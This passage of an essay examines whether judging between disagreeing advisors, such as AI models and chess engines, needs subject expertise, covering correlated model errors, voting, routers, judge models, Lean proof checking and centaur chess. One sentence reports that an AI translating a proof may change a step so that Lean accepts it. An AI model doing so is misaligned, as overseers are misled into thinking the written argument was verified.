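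Using one AI to mark another's answers carries the same risk. Kim and colleagues found that each judge model overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked wrong answers as correct when it had made the same mistakes. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of questions with trusted answers to measure each advisor's accuracy and find the errors they share. Someone has to supply those answers, but that person doesn't have to be the arbiter or do it for every dispute.

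### Recognising the type of case

Following one advisor on tax and another on contracts is simple because the topics are easy to tell apart. Other types of case can be harder to distinguish. Suppose a housing charity asks two advisors whether eviction notices are valid. Half the notices fall under the ordinary rules and half under an exception. The table shows the percentage of notices for which each policy gives the right answer.

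| Policy | Ordinary notices | Exceptions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow A | 90 | 60 | 75 |
| Always follow B | 70 | 85 | 77.5 |
| Follow A on ordinary notices and B on exceptions | 90 | 85 | 87.5 |

Matching the advisor to the case is ten points better than always following B. An arbiter who always mistook the type would follow the worse advisor every time and be right in 65 percent of cases. If the arbiter recognises either type with probability c, then

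accuracy = 0.65 + 0.225c.

The arbiter does better than B alone only if c exceeds about 0.56, and at c = 0.8 its accuracy is 83 percent. In a single case, switching from B to A raises the chance of a right answer by 20 percentage points if the notice is ordinary and lowers it by 25 if it is an exception, so the arbiter should switch only when it is more than about 56 percent sure that the notice is ordinary.

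That is a low bar, which lends some support to the view that arbitration is a separate skill. But telling the two types apart may take knowledge of housing law. If only a housing lawyer can spot the exception, judging between the advisors depends on subject expertise. This is the most serious objection to the view, and it also applies to the chess amateurs, because knowing how an engine judges certain types of position is useful only to someone who can recognise those positions.

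The best reply is that recognising the type of case can take much less knowledge than deciding it. Suppose the exception covers tenants who live with their landlord. A caseworker can find out whether a tenant does so by asking one question, without knowing what the law says about such tenants. If the advisors' errors are independent, a caseworker who always identifies the type will have a selection accuracy of 79 percent, compared with 53 percent from always following B. If the caseworker could have answered only 60 percent of the disputed questions unaided, the other 19 points count as arbitration skill.

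The reply is weaker if the exception depends on the wording of an old statute that only a lawyer would recognise. Even in the easy version, somebody had to realise that living with a landlord might matter and test the advisors separately on such cases. A caseworker could do that with a lawyer's help or by noticing a pattern in past mistakes, but an overall score would never have shown that these cases needed a separate test.

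### What a proof checker can settle

In mathematics, an arbiter can sometimes use a computer to settle whether a proof is valid. The proof must be formal, which means it spells out every step in enough detail for the computer to check it against the rules of logic. Lean is the most popular program for this among mathematicians, and AI can now write the proofs. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) reports that people spent about 20 work-years on the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture about packing spheres, while Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took 11 days and runs to 13 million lines.

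If two advisors disagree about whether such a proof is valid, an arbiter who knows no mathematics can run Lean to find out. Checking a large proof may require a large computer. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, reports that an attempt to check the Fermat proof ran out of memory and that the check was completed on a 96-core machine that Anthropic provided.

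But Lean only checks a proof of the statement someone has written in its language, and that statement may not mean what people think. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance, in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for any whole numbers a, b and c and any n of at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a whole number, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. One advisor could therefore submit a valid proof of the real theorem and another a valid disproof of this faulty version, and Lean would accept both. The arbiter has to know that Fermat's theorem excludes zero to see that the advisors are answering different questions.

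Karazoupis (2026) deliberately produced such a mismatch in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The paper's altered version of the conjecture used a kind of subtraction in which 6 − 20 gives 0, so the primes 3 and 3 satisfied it for every even number from 6 upwards. The proof passed all six checks, although 3 + 3 was the correct sum for only one of the 999,998 numbers in a separate test. Anyone who tried the number 20 could have noticed the problem, so non-experts can catch some faulty statements by testing a few simple examples.

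Mismatches also occur without any intention to mislead. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, some with Lean code. Xena counts about 38 cases, out of 290 theorems with code, in which the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not said that it did. For example, the code for a paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question open since 1960, proves one of the paper's corollaries.

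A written proof can differ from its formal version even when both have the same theorem. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *NAVIER–STOKES LOST IN TRANSLATION*, argue that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. An AI translating a written proof may change a step so that Lean will accept it. Lean's acceptance then establishes the formal theorem, but not that the written argument is correct. If the advisors disagree about the paper's reasoning, the arbiter needs someone who can compare the two versions.

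A mathematician who knows Lean can usually check a short statement easily. Checking is much harder for the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem listing the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, which the company Axiom has also proved in Lean. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. The author thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom managed to prove it. That inference also takes mathematical knowledge, because it depends on how likely a mistaken definition would be to make the theorem false.

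## The view that a fixed rule should combine the advisors

One attraction of the third view is consistency. If an organisation chooses a combination rule in advance and keeps to it, the same answers always lead to the same decision, regardless of who is on duty or how persuasive one advisor sounds.

This consistency helps even an arbiter who knows the advisors' records exactly. In the earlier example of advisors who are right 90 and 70 percent of the time, an arbiter who always follows the better one settles 79 percent of disputes correctly. An arbiter who tries to guess which disputes are in the other 21 percent, and sides with the weaker advisor that often, settles only 0.79² + 0.21² = 67 percent correctly if the guesses are no better than chance.

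### Voting

Two advisors who disagree on a yes/no question tie in a vote, so a majority vote needs a third. Suppose three advisors are each right 80 percent of the time and make independent errors. All three are right in 0.8³ = 51.2 percent of cases and exactly two in 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4 percent, so the majority is right 89.6 percent of the time.

The third advisor acts as an arbiter when the first two disagree. That happens in 32 percent of cases, and the third agrees with the right one in 80 percent of those, which again gives an accuracy of 0.64 + 0.32 × 0.8 = 0.896. A person with a selection accuracy of 75 percent would reach 0.88, so asking another equally good model would work slightly better than asking that person.

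Shared errors reduce the benefit. Suppose three advisors are each right on 80 percent of questions, but all three are wrong on the same 10 percent. Each is then right on 80 of the other 90 questions in every hundred, or 8/9 of them. If their errors on those questions are independent, the majority is right on 3(8/9)² − 2(8/9)³ = 96.6 percent of them, and on 86.9 percent of all questions.

Adding more advisors cannot remove the trap. If advisors who are each right 80 percent of the time made independent errors, a growing panel of them would approach perfect accuracy, but in this example the panel never passes 90 percent. Let p(S) be the chance that a voter is right in circumstances S. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, as the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate approaches the probability that p(S) is below one half. Here p(S) is 0 when there is a trap and 8/9 when there isn't, so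 the error rate approaches 10 percent. Questions that are merely hard for everyone reduce accuracy less, because a large enough majority will get them right as long as each voter is right more than half the time.

The limit holds even without a sharp line between traps and other questions. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) uses a model in which each advisor's answer depends on a hidden score, and the scores tend to rise and fall together across questions. If advisors are right 80 percent of the time and their scores have a correlation of 0.5, even a panel of unlimited size is wrong on about 12 percent of questions.

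A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best advisor alone. If one advisor is right 90 percent of the time and two others are each right 70 percent of the time, with independent errors, the majority is right only 86.8 percent of the time. The best advisor is right and both others are wrong in 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 8.1 percent of cases, while the reverse happens in 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 4.9 percent, so the rule should follow the best advisor even when the others outvote it. If the weaker advisors were each right 80 percent of the time, the figures would be 3.6 and 6.4 percent, and the rule should follow the majority.

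A weighted vote handles both cases. When errors are independent, the best weight for an advisor with accuracy a is ln(a/(1 − a)), which is 2.20 for 90 percent, 1.39 for 80 percent and 0.85 for 70 percent. Two advisors at 70 percent have a combined weight of 1.69 and lose to one at 90 percent, while two at 80 percent have 2.77 and win. The organisation needs to know the accuracies to set the weights, but rough estimates may be enough. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) estimated them from the models' answers alone, and the resulting vote scored 72.3 percent on multiple-choice questions, compared with 73.3 percent for a method that used known answers.

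### Averaging

For numerical estimates, a fixed rule such as averaging can beat even an arbiter who always picks the better advisor. If the truth is 100 and the estimates are 90 and 120, their average is 105, which is off by 5, while the arbiter picks 90 and is off by 10. The average of two estimates is closer to the truth than either one whenever the truth lies in the middle half of the gap between them, which here runs from 97.5 to 112.5.

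Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, gave a formula for how much averaging helps:

squared error of the average = average squared error − spread.

The spread is the average squared distance between the estimates and their mean. In the example, the squared errors are 100 and 400, so their average is 250. Each estimate is 15 from the mean, so the spread is 225. The difference is 25, which is the squared error of the mean estimate, since it is off by 5. The formula holds because, for any set of numbers, the average of the squares equals the square of the average plus the variance. The variance of the advisors' errors is the same as the spread of their estimates, because subtracting the truth from every estimate doesn't change the distances between them.

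The same formula works for probabilities. Suppose two advisors give an event probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8, and it happens, so the right answer was 1. The average forecast is 0.7, with a squared error of 0.09. The advisors' individual squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10, and the spread is 0.01, so the formula holds (0.09 = 0.10 − 0.01).

Averaging gained little this time because both forecasts erred on the same side. A perfect arbiter would have picked 0.8, with a squared error of 0.04. An arbiter who picks the better forecast with probability q has an expected squared error of 0.16 − 0.12q, which is below the average's 0.09 only if q exceeds about 0.58. A moderately skilled arbiter could therefore beat the average, but one who guesses, with q = 0.5, would do worse.

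Because the spread is never negative, the average always does at least as well as the typical advisor, though not necessarily as well as the best. The arbiter can calculate the spread without knowing the truth. The advisors' average squared error must be at least as large as the spread, but it can be large even when the spread is small, because the advisors may all be wrong in the same direction.

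Krogh and Vedelsby used this to choose which answers to obtain. They trained five small networks to fit a curve, and at each step obtained the true value at the point, out of 800 random ones, where the networks' outputs differed most. The networks learned faster this way than when the points were picked at random. An organisation with little expert time could similarly send its experts the questions on which the AI advisors' estimates differ most, though this would never reveal an error that all the advisors share.

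Averaging the answers of AI advisors helps less when their errors tend to go in the same direction. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) gave models Fermi questions, which ask for a rough estimate of a quantity that is hard to look up. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59, so 30 estimates were equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones. Mistakes in the answer key explained little of this correlation, and choosing models from different families did not clearly help.

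### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* is the largest of these comparisons. Besides the 71 models described earlier, Kim and colleagues compared 349 models on about 12,000 questions, most with ten options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random guessing. Models that shared a developer or a basic design were more likely to do this. But one Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to more than 99 percent of the questions that both got wrong.

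More accurate models also agree more often because they are both right, so a fair measure of similarity has to allow for that. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracies. Two advisors who are each right on 80 percent of yes/no questions should agree on 68 percent of them. If they are both wrong on 12 percent, they actually agree on 84 percent, so their similarity is 0.16/0.32 = 0.5. The full measure also takes account of the probability each model gives to every option. By this measure too, the more capable models were, the more alike their mistakes became.

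Comparing models in pairs can still understate how often they all fail together. Chen gave 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, a set of 330 competition mathematics problems, and all of them failed on the same 17, or 5.2 percent. The correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3 percent. The measured figure is uncertain because it is based on so few problems, but it suggests that nearly every model gets some questions wrong for a common reason, much like the trap in the voting example.

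*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested nine models on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each model was right about two-thirds of the time. If their errors had been independent, a unanimous answer would have been right 99.99 percent of the time, but it was right 90.9 percent of the time. Weighting the votes recovered at most 11 percent of the accuracy lost to shared errors, even when the researchers set the weights using the correct answers.

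An arbiter can find some shared errors without an answer key by asking the advisors about a statement and its opposite. Gorbett and colleagues asked models whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether it is larger. Only one of these is true, so two models that accept both share an error. In the worst case, 37 percent of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and this check could prove an error in some of those cases. It misses the error when both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent.

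Choosing more varied advisors reduces shared errors somewhat. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by compressing their answers to open-ended prompts. Two texts with similar patterns take up less space when compressed together, so poor compression suggests the models write differently. Groups of five models chosen for this difference gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally able groups, but only slightly more right answers. Part of the drop in wrong answers came from questions on which no three models agreed, so the group gave no answer.

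### Stacking

An organisation can train a program to combine the advisors instead of setting the weights by hand. *Stacked Generalization* (Wolpert, 1992) describes how to do this with programs that learn from examples. Suppose a café wants to use two forecasting programs to predict its weekly sales from 50 weeks of past figures.

1. Remove one week from the data and train both programs on the other 49.
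2. Ask both programs to predict the missing week. Suppose they predict 110 and 95, and the true figure was 100. Record the three numbers together.
3. Put the week back and repeat the first two steps for each of the other weeks, which gives 50 such records.
4. Train a third program on the records, so that it learns to predict the true figure from the two forecasts.
5. Retrain the first two programs on all 50 weeks, ask them about next week, and give their forecasts to the third program, which produces the final answer.

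Removing each week matters because a program could memorise the weeks it has seen, and its record on those would overstate its accuracy. Language models don't need to be retrained for this, because they can be tested on questions with known answers that they haven't seen.

The third program can produce a number that neither advisor proposed, so it can correct shared errors, but only those that follow a pattern in the records. If both forecasts are always 10 too high, it will learn to subtract 10. A perfect chooser would still be 10 too high, and so would an average.

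In this form, the third program contains no knowledge of cafés, only the advisors' records. It is therefore a counterexample to the strict claim that judging between advisors requires subject expertise, although someone still had to supply 50 correct answers. *Issues in Stacked Generalization* found that stacking works best when the third program also receives the advisors' confidence. With AI advisors, this could mean recording the probability each gives to its answer, if that probability has some relation to how often the advisor is right.

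### Routers

Wolpert also allowed the third program to use the question as an input, so it can learn which advisor is better on which kinds of question. Routers for language models choose between models in this way, usually before any model has answered. One of the simplest routers converts a new question into a list of numbers, finds the most similar questions in a collection with known results, and sends the new question to the model that did best on those.

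*The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 routers on five collections of questions. The simple lookup method was among the best two on all five, and the top five routers differed by only 0.22 points on average. Yet the best configurations scored 10.6 to 29.4 points below a perfect chooser. Training eight routers on ten times as many questions, with larger and better-tuned language encoders, improved them by 1.24 points on average.

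The routers did badly on questions that few models could answer. In one collection with nine models, questions that at most three models answered correctly made up 14 percent of the total but accounted for 65 percent of the shortfall. Lu and colleagues conclude that routers mostly learn which models are good overall, and learn little about which one will be right on a particular question.

A second large comparison supports the same conclusion. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested routers on 20 small models and 15 datasets. According to averages in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026), the best single model scored 68.0 percent and the best router 71.9. Always using the best model for each dataset, which is the earlier policy of following one advisor on tax and another on contracts, would have scored 73.1. The best router therefore achieved most of the gain available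 from topic records, but no more. A perfect chooser would have scored 91.6. In a separate test with larger models, the commercial service OpenRouter did not beat the best single model.

Letting a language model choose did not help either. Chen showed GPT-5-mini each question and a summary of 15 models' strengths, and asked it to pick a model. It picked the best overall model every time. A question seldom shows much about which of several good models will answer it correctly, so a person who saw only the question would have the same difficulty.

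The table compares the percentages for votes and a router with those for the best single model and a perfect chooser. The image test is from *Hidden Clones* (2026), which combined 17 models that answer questions about pictures.

| Test | Rule | Best single model | Rule's result | Perfect chooser | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colombian law, 15 models | Majority vote | 90.5 | 84.3 | 98.4 | Manrique and colleagues |
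| Pairs of sentences, nine models | Majority vote | 71.8 | 72.0 | 94.9 | *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* |
| Questions about images, 17 models | Weighted vote | 86.3 | 86.7 | 95.1 | *Hidden Clones* |
| Fifteen datasets, 20 small models | Best router | 68.0 | 71.9 | 91.6 | *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* |

None of these rules did much better than the best single model, and one did worse. The vote was wrong on every question in a group that made up 2.5 percent of the image test, while the best model scored 79 percent on that group. Five of the 17 models belonged to one family, and their shared errors helped to outvote the best model.

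The perfect chooser scores 8 to 23 points higher than the better of the rule and the best model. This gap leaves room for a person to improve on both, but it may exaggerate how much, because when many models choose among few options, one model will often be right by luck. Lu and colleagues tested this by having each model answer ten times and counting its majority answer. The perfect chooser's score fell only from 82.7 to 81.7 percent, so luck explained little of the gap in that test.

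### Judge models

A judge model reads the advisors' answers, so it has more information than a router. In *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model attempt each question repeatedly and had a judge rank the arguments without seeing the final answers. A majority vote was right 63.8 percent of the time. A rule that combined the vote with the judge's ranking was right about 70.9 percent of the time, mainly because it recovered right answers that had fewer votes than a common wrong answer.

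The judge was least useful on the questions where it could have helped most, those that the first model almost never answered correctly. On these, it ranked right arguments below wrong ones more often than chance. Even when the researchers always showed it two right arguments and six wrong ones, the judge did worse on questions that the first model rarely solved, so a shortage of right arguments does not fully explain the result. Advocates of domain expertise would expect this, since wrong arguments on such questions are presumably hard to recognise without the knowledge needed to answer them.

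In *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), judges that read the full reasoning solved seven more visual puzzles than a majority vote did, and the right answer was in the minority each time. But often none of the answers is right. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), models answered each question 16 times, and the majority was right on 78.4 percent of questions. When the majority was wrong, the right answer appeared among the 16 only 43 percent of the time, so even a perfect judge would have reached just 87.7 percent.

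A judge model therefore relies partly on its own knowledge of the subject, and it may also favour models similar to itself. Goel and colleagues had a large Qwen model mark other models' answers. It marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 percent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51 percent against 41). Across nine judges, models more similar to the judge received higher marks, even after accounting for those models' accuracy.

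Using several judges helps little if they are all similar. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three small models reached the correct verdict 89.61 percent of the time, compared with 89.55 percent for the best single judge.

### Combining physicians and models by rule

People can also be among the advisors, and their mistakes tend to differ more from the models' mistakes than the models' mistakes differ from one another. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) combined physicians' diagnoses of 2,133 written cases with those of five models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The physicians and models answered separately, and no person then chose between their diagnoses.

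Each physician or model gave a ranked list of possible diagnoses. The rule gave a diagnosis 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. It multiplied these points by a weight for the source's accuracy, then added them up across sources. Suppose a physician lists pulmonary embolism and then pneumonia, one model lists pneumonia and then pulmonary embolism, and another lists heart failure and then pulmonary embolism. With equal weights, pulmonary embolism wins with 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 2 points, against 1.5 for pneumonia and 1 for heart failure, although only one of the three sources ranked it first.

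Groups that combined physicians and models did better than groups of only physicians or only models. The five models together outperformed 85 percent of the individual physicians, yet adding even one physician to a single model improved its results. When a model left the correct diagnosis off its list, a physician listed it 30 to 38 percent of the time, depending on the model. The models agreed with one another more than with the physicians, especially when they were wrong.

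These figures describe old models, and physicians may add less to current ones. In the study, adding people helped the weakest model most and the strongest model least, and current models are far stronger than any of the five. The cases were also written summaries that editors may have picked for their teaching value, so they might not resemble those of ordinary patients.

A fixed rule can also reduce how often a second person is needed. In a confirmation tree, a physician and an AI answer separately, and a second physician decides only if they disagree. If all three are right 80 percent of the time on yes/no questions and make independent errors, the method is right 89.6 percent of the time, the same as a majority vote of all three, but it needs the second physician in only 32 percent of cases. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compared this method with giving people AI advice and explanations,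 and concluded that combining independent judgements improves accuracy.

### Where rules fail

A rule that uses only the advisors' answers cannot detect a new error that they all share, but a person with subject expertise might, as in the earlier case of the overwatered houseplant.

Rules also depend on conditions staying the same. Wolpert notes that stacking assumes an advisor's performance on the held-out examples is a good guide to its performance on new ones. Suppose a firm always follows the advisor that was right 90 percent of the time over the one that was right 70 percent of the time, and then a software update swaps their accuracies. The firm's accuracy falls to 70 percent, and it is right in only 21 percent of the cases where the advisors disagree. Gorbett and colleagues measured a similar loss when they trained a program to detect false claims that two models had both accepted.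 Given one false and one true claim, the program rated the false one as more suspicious 82 percent of the time on familiar datasets, but only 64 to 66 percent on new ones. Regular tests on recent questions would reveal such a decline, if someone can still supply the right answers.

Some answers cannot be averaged. If one advisor proposes opening a shop in Leeds and another in Bristol, a site halfway between them may have no customers. Written answers can also be hard to count. The physicians and models in the study by Zöller and colleagues described their diagnoses in 63,732 different ways, and the researchers had to match these to 18,130 standard medical concepts before the rule could add up points. The matching relied on a dictionary of medical terms, so the rule still depended on domain expertise, though not from whoever used it.

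Voting can also produce answers that contradict one another. Suppose three advisors consider whether a supplier owes damages, which requires both a valid contract and a breach of it.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Damages owed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Advisor B | Yes | No | No |
| Advisor C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each advisor is consistent, but a majority accepts each condition for damages while a majority also rejects damages. A rule that counts only votes on the conditions would therefore award damages, and one that counts only votes on the conclusion would not. Whoever writes the rule has to choose between them, and a lawyer may have good reasons to trust the advisors' answers to one of the three questions more than their answers to the others.

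A vote is also the wrong way to settle a dispute over aims. Suppose three advisors agree on the chances that an operation will relieve a patient's pain or cause a serious complication, but two recommend it and one advises against it. The two-to-one vote reflects how the advisors weigh pain against risk, and the patient may weigh them differently. A rule could usefully combine the advisors' estimates, but the patient would still have to decide whether the operation is worth the risk.

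## Do stronger chess players choose better between engines?

Chess is a good place to test these views because most serious players have an Elo rating, a measure of playing strength based on past results. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 75 percent against them, counting a draw as half a win. If choosing between engines takes chess knowledge, players with higher ratings should also do better when engines advise them. If it is a separate skill, ratings should matter less, and some people should consistently do well with engines whatever their rating.

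### A team in which the human could only choose

*The "Dreihirn"* (Althöfer, 1985) describes one of the earliest experiments, in which two chess computers and a person played as a team (the name is German for "triple brain"). At each turn, Althöfer entered the position into both computers, a Mephisto II and a Mephisto III, and each displayed a move. If they proposed the same move, he had to play it. Otherwise, he had to choose one of the two.

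Althöfer was a mathematician who had played tournament chess for ten years. He had noticed that chess computers played without a plan when their opponent was passive, and he hoped that they would avoid crude tactical errors while he supplied the plan. He also decided how long they could calculate, allowing more time in complicated positions, so the team's results depended on his use of time as well as his choices between moves.

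Eight club players each played the team twice, and the most successful ones then each played it twice more. Dreihirn won 7 of the 20 games and lost 13. There were no draws, perhaps because Althöfer chose the sharper move, the one leading to a more double-edged position, whenever he had a choice. That policy is close to a combination rule. Althöfer expected a program to take over his job eventually, though he didn't yet know what criteria it should use.

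For one game, a loss to Axel Boldt, Althöfer published both machines' proposals at every turn. They disagreed on 21 of the 33 moves, and he sided with Mephisto II on 13 and Mephisto III on 8. At move 25, a quiet rook move would have won, but neither machine proposed it, so he could not have chosen it. At move 28, one machine proposed a knight move and the other a queen move. Althöfer picked the knight move and overlooked that Boldt could reply with a decisive queen sacrifice. The queen move would have left the position unclear.

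A stronger player might have seen the sacrifice at move 28, as supporters of domain expertise would predict. Greater strength could not have helped at move 25, because the rules allowed the human to choose only between the engines' two moves. These are only two decisions, though. Running a modern engine on the other 19 disagreements would show how often Althöfer picked the better move, which is the closest chess equivalent of selection accuracy.

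### How much did the human add?

The team's seven wins in 20 games do not show whether the human helped, because Althöfer doesn't report what either machine would have scored alone against the same opponents.

Later versions beat much stronger opponents. In List-3-Hirn, each of two programs listed several moves and the human chose from both lists. Althöfer (1998) reports that this team, with himself as the human, beat the grandmaster Arthur Yusupov 5–3 at shuffle chess. The pieces in shuffle chess start in random order along the back row, so players cannot rely on memorised openings. The result is impressive for an amateur, but it has the same gap, since the programs might also have beaten Yusupov without Althöfer. Eight games are also very few. If two equally strong sides played eight games without draws, a given side would score at least 5 points 36 percent of the time.

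Althöfer estimated his own contribution. *Double Stockfish with CCC as Boss vs. Houdini 3 Match*, a discussion on a computer-chess forum, quotes a formula from his project's website that puts the team 200 Elo points above its programs, give or take 50. Althöfer (2000) also wrote that experiments had shown an amateur improving much stronger programs "by more than a class", and a class in chess is usually 200 points. If the formula applied to the 1985 games, the machines alone would have scored about 3 out of 20. The forum discussion doesn't include the games behind the estimate, so it is better to treat the estimate as Althöfer's judgement than as a measurement.

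According to the same passage, the estimate should also hold for other people of average club strength. If so, a person far weaker than the programs could still improve on their play, and it would matter little which club player did the choosing. The estimate does not establish whether a grandmaster would add 400 points or a beginner would add none.

A person who can only choose among the programs' proposals can still carry out a plan. In a newsgroup post, Althöfer described a 1994 game in which Dreihirn reached a very bad position against a program called Schach 3.0. At moves 30 and 35 he chose quiet pawn moves that prepared a counterattack, and Dreihirn eventually won. He thought most ordinary programs would have lost from that position. However, Schach 3.0 retreated a knight to the wrong square, after which he believed any average program could have won.

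Althöfer's 1985 report also proposed a way to compare two people. Each would have the same pair of machines, and the two teams would play each other. Since both players would get advice of the same quality, a player who kept winning would have to be choosing better or, if the rules didn't fix the machines' time, managing that time better.

The match would address the question directly if the two players' ratings differed by 200 points. The stronger player would score about 75 percent if the whole rating advantage carried over to choosing between engines, and about 50 percent if none of it did. About 40 games would be enough to tell these apart. Detecting a smaller advantage, such as a 55 percent score, would take between 200 and 400 games, depending on how many were draws.

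### The 2005 freestyle tournament

In freestyle chess, players may use any help they like. A centaur is a human who may consult engines during a game and makes the final choice. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's page on Ingo Althöfer, he and his former student Timo Klaustermeyer introduced the format at a blitz event in 2004.

The 2005 tournament behind Kasparov's claim about "better process" was much larger. About 50 teams entered the qualifier, and grandmasters and other titled players joined in the next stage. The winners, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, had American ratings of only 1685 and 1381. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that they beat the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov and a colleague rated above 2600 in the final, by 2.5 to 1.5. Without computers, a player rated 1,000 points higher is expected to score 99.7 percent, so the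 stronger players had lost most of their usual advantage.

It is less clear that the amateurs won by choosing better between engines. They did compare engines, mainly Shredder and Fritz, and knew their habits well. But three games of the final were draws, and the amateurs won the other from an opening they had prepared. In the winners' report for ChessBase, Stephen says he had tested ideas in this opening in hundreds of games on an engine server. At move 16 he pushed a pawn to f6, an idea he had found in a correspondence game. The preparation lasted until move 18. Each move added 15 seconds to the amateurs' clock, so by then they had more time than at the start.

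This is chess knowledge, but a rating may not reflect it. Someone may know one opening deeply and still lose most tournament games through tactical mistakes that an engine would prevent. Cramton and Stephen's ratings therefore probably understated the knowledge that mattered in this format.

In the same game, the amateurs also overruled their advisors. At move 23, almost every engine recommended a small pawn move. The amateurs played a queen move instead, because it drove Black's queen to a worse square for advancing the central pawns. Judging that plan themselves took some understanding of chess. But they admitted that very complex positions were their main weakness, and that they had probably been in a losing position in one quarter-final game.

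The other results favour strong players. ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) reports that six of the eight quarter-finalist teams included titled players. Neither version of Hydra, a chess machine with 16 or 32 processors, reached the quarter-finals. The only quarter-finalist to play without human intervention lost heavily to a grandmaster who used a weaker computer. Before the semi-finals, ChessBase concluded that a grandmaster with a computer was the most powerful chess-playing entity in the world.

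These facts are consistent with chess strength helping and a good method making up for a lack of it, but they don't show how much chess strength helps. Six out of eight would be a high proportion if a third of the teams in the main event had titled players, but not if three-quarters did. The amateurs did well over more than one match, scoring 6 out of 7 in the qualifier and 6.5 out of 8 in the main event, and finished a full point ahead of the field both times. But a tournament with dozens of teams will sometimes have a surprising winner, and Kasparov made this one famous because it was surprising.

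Move quality is another measure of what people added. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, Kenneth Regan used a later engine, Stockfish 4, to assess play in eight freestyle tournaments from 2005 to 2008 and in computer-only events of the same period. Freestyle teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched Stockfish's choice of move, but their average error was slightly larger than the computers'. A team could match Stockfish more often and still have a larger average error if its few mistakes were serious. The comparison covers freestyle teams as a group, so it doesn't show whether the stronger players chose better.

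### The 2014 Freestyle Battle

By 2014 engines were much stronger, and most leading teams used several. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) describes an online tournament in which 30 entrants could play each round either as centaurs or by letting an engine play automatically. After 18 of the 29 rounds, centaurs led engines 53.5–42.5 in their 96 games against each other. The table gives this score by colour.

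| Centaurs' games against engines | Won | Drawn | Lost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With White | 20 | 30 | 4 | 65% |
| With Black | 4 | 29 | 9 | 44% |
| Total | 24 | 59 | 13 | 56% |

The centaurs had White, which has a small advantage from moving first, in 54 of the 96 games. Weighting the two colours equally lowers their score to about 54 percent, a lead of about 30 Elo points. That is far below Althöfer's estimate of 200, although freestyle players can do much more than choose between proposals. With this many games and draws, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, so luck could account for much of the lead.

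Good hardware could offset the human contribution. A private engine called Cryptic, which ran on unusually powerful computers, won 4 games against centaurs, lost 4 and drew 22. Against all the other engines, centaurs scored 58 percent.

A game between William Fuller and Erdogan Günes shows how agreement between engines could mislead a centaur. Günes, playing Black, had a winning queen check at move 34 (34...Qh4+), but it relied on a rook sacrifice whose benefit appeared only about ten moves later. Several engines rated the position roughly equal after either the check or a rook move, 34...Ra4. Günes trusted them and chose the rook move, which led to an equal endgame. Fuller saw that the engine Komodo was analysing the check and recognised how strong the move was.

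Nickel later gave the position to five engines on the same computer. Stockfish needed three minutes to find the winning check, Rybka five, Komodo about seven and Deep Fritz eleven. Houdini took 80 minutes to show any sign that the check might be better than a draw. Günes had spent three and a half minutes on the move. In that time on that computer, only Stockfish would have found the check, so following the majority would have led to the same mistake Günes made.

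A quick test could settle the question. When Nickel entered the check and the next few obvious moves by hand, Stockfish found the rook sacrifice in about half a minute. A centaur could have run the same test, but only after suspecting that the check deserved a closer look. Fuller's chess knowledge probably helped, since he had recently become an international master in correspondence chess. It also helped that the engine he was watching happened to be considering the right move.

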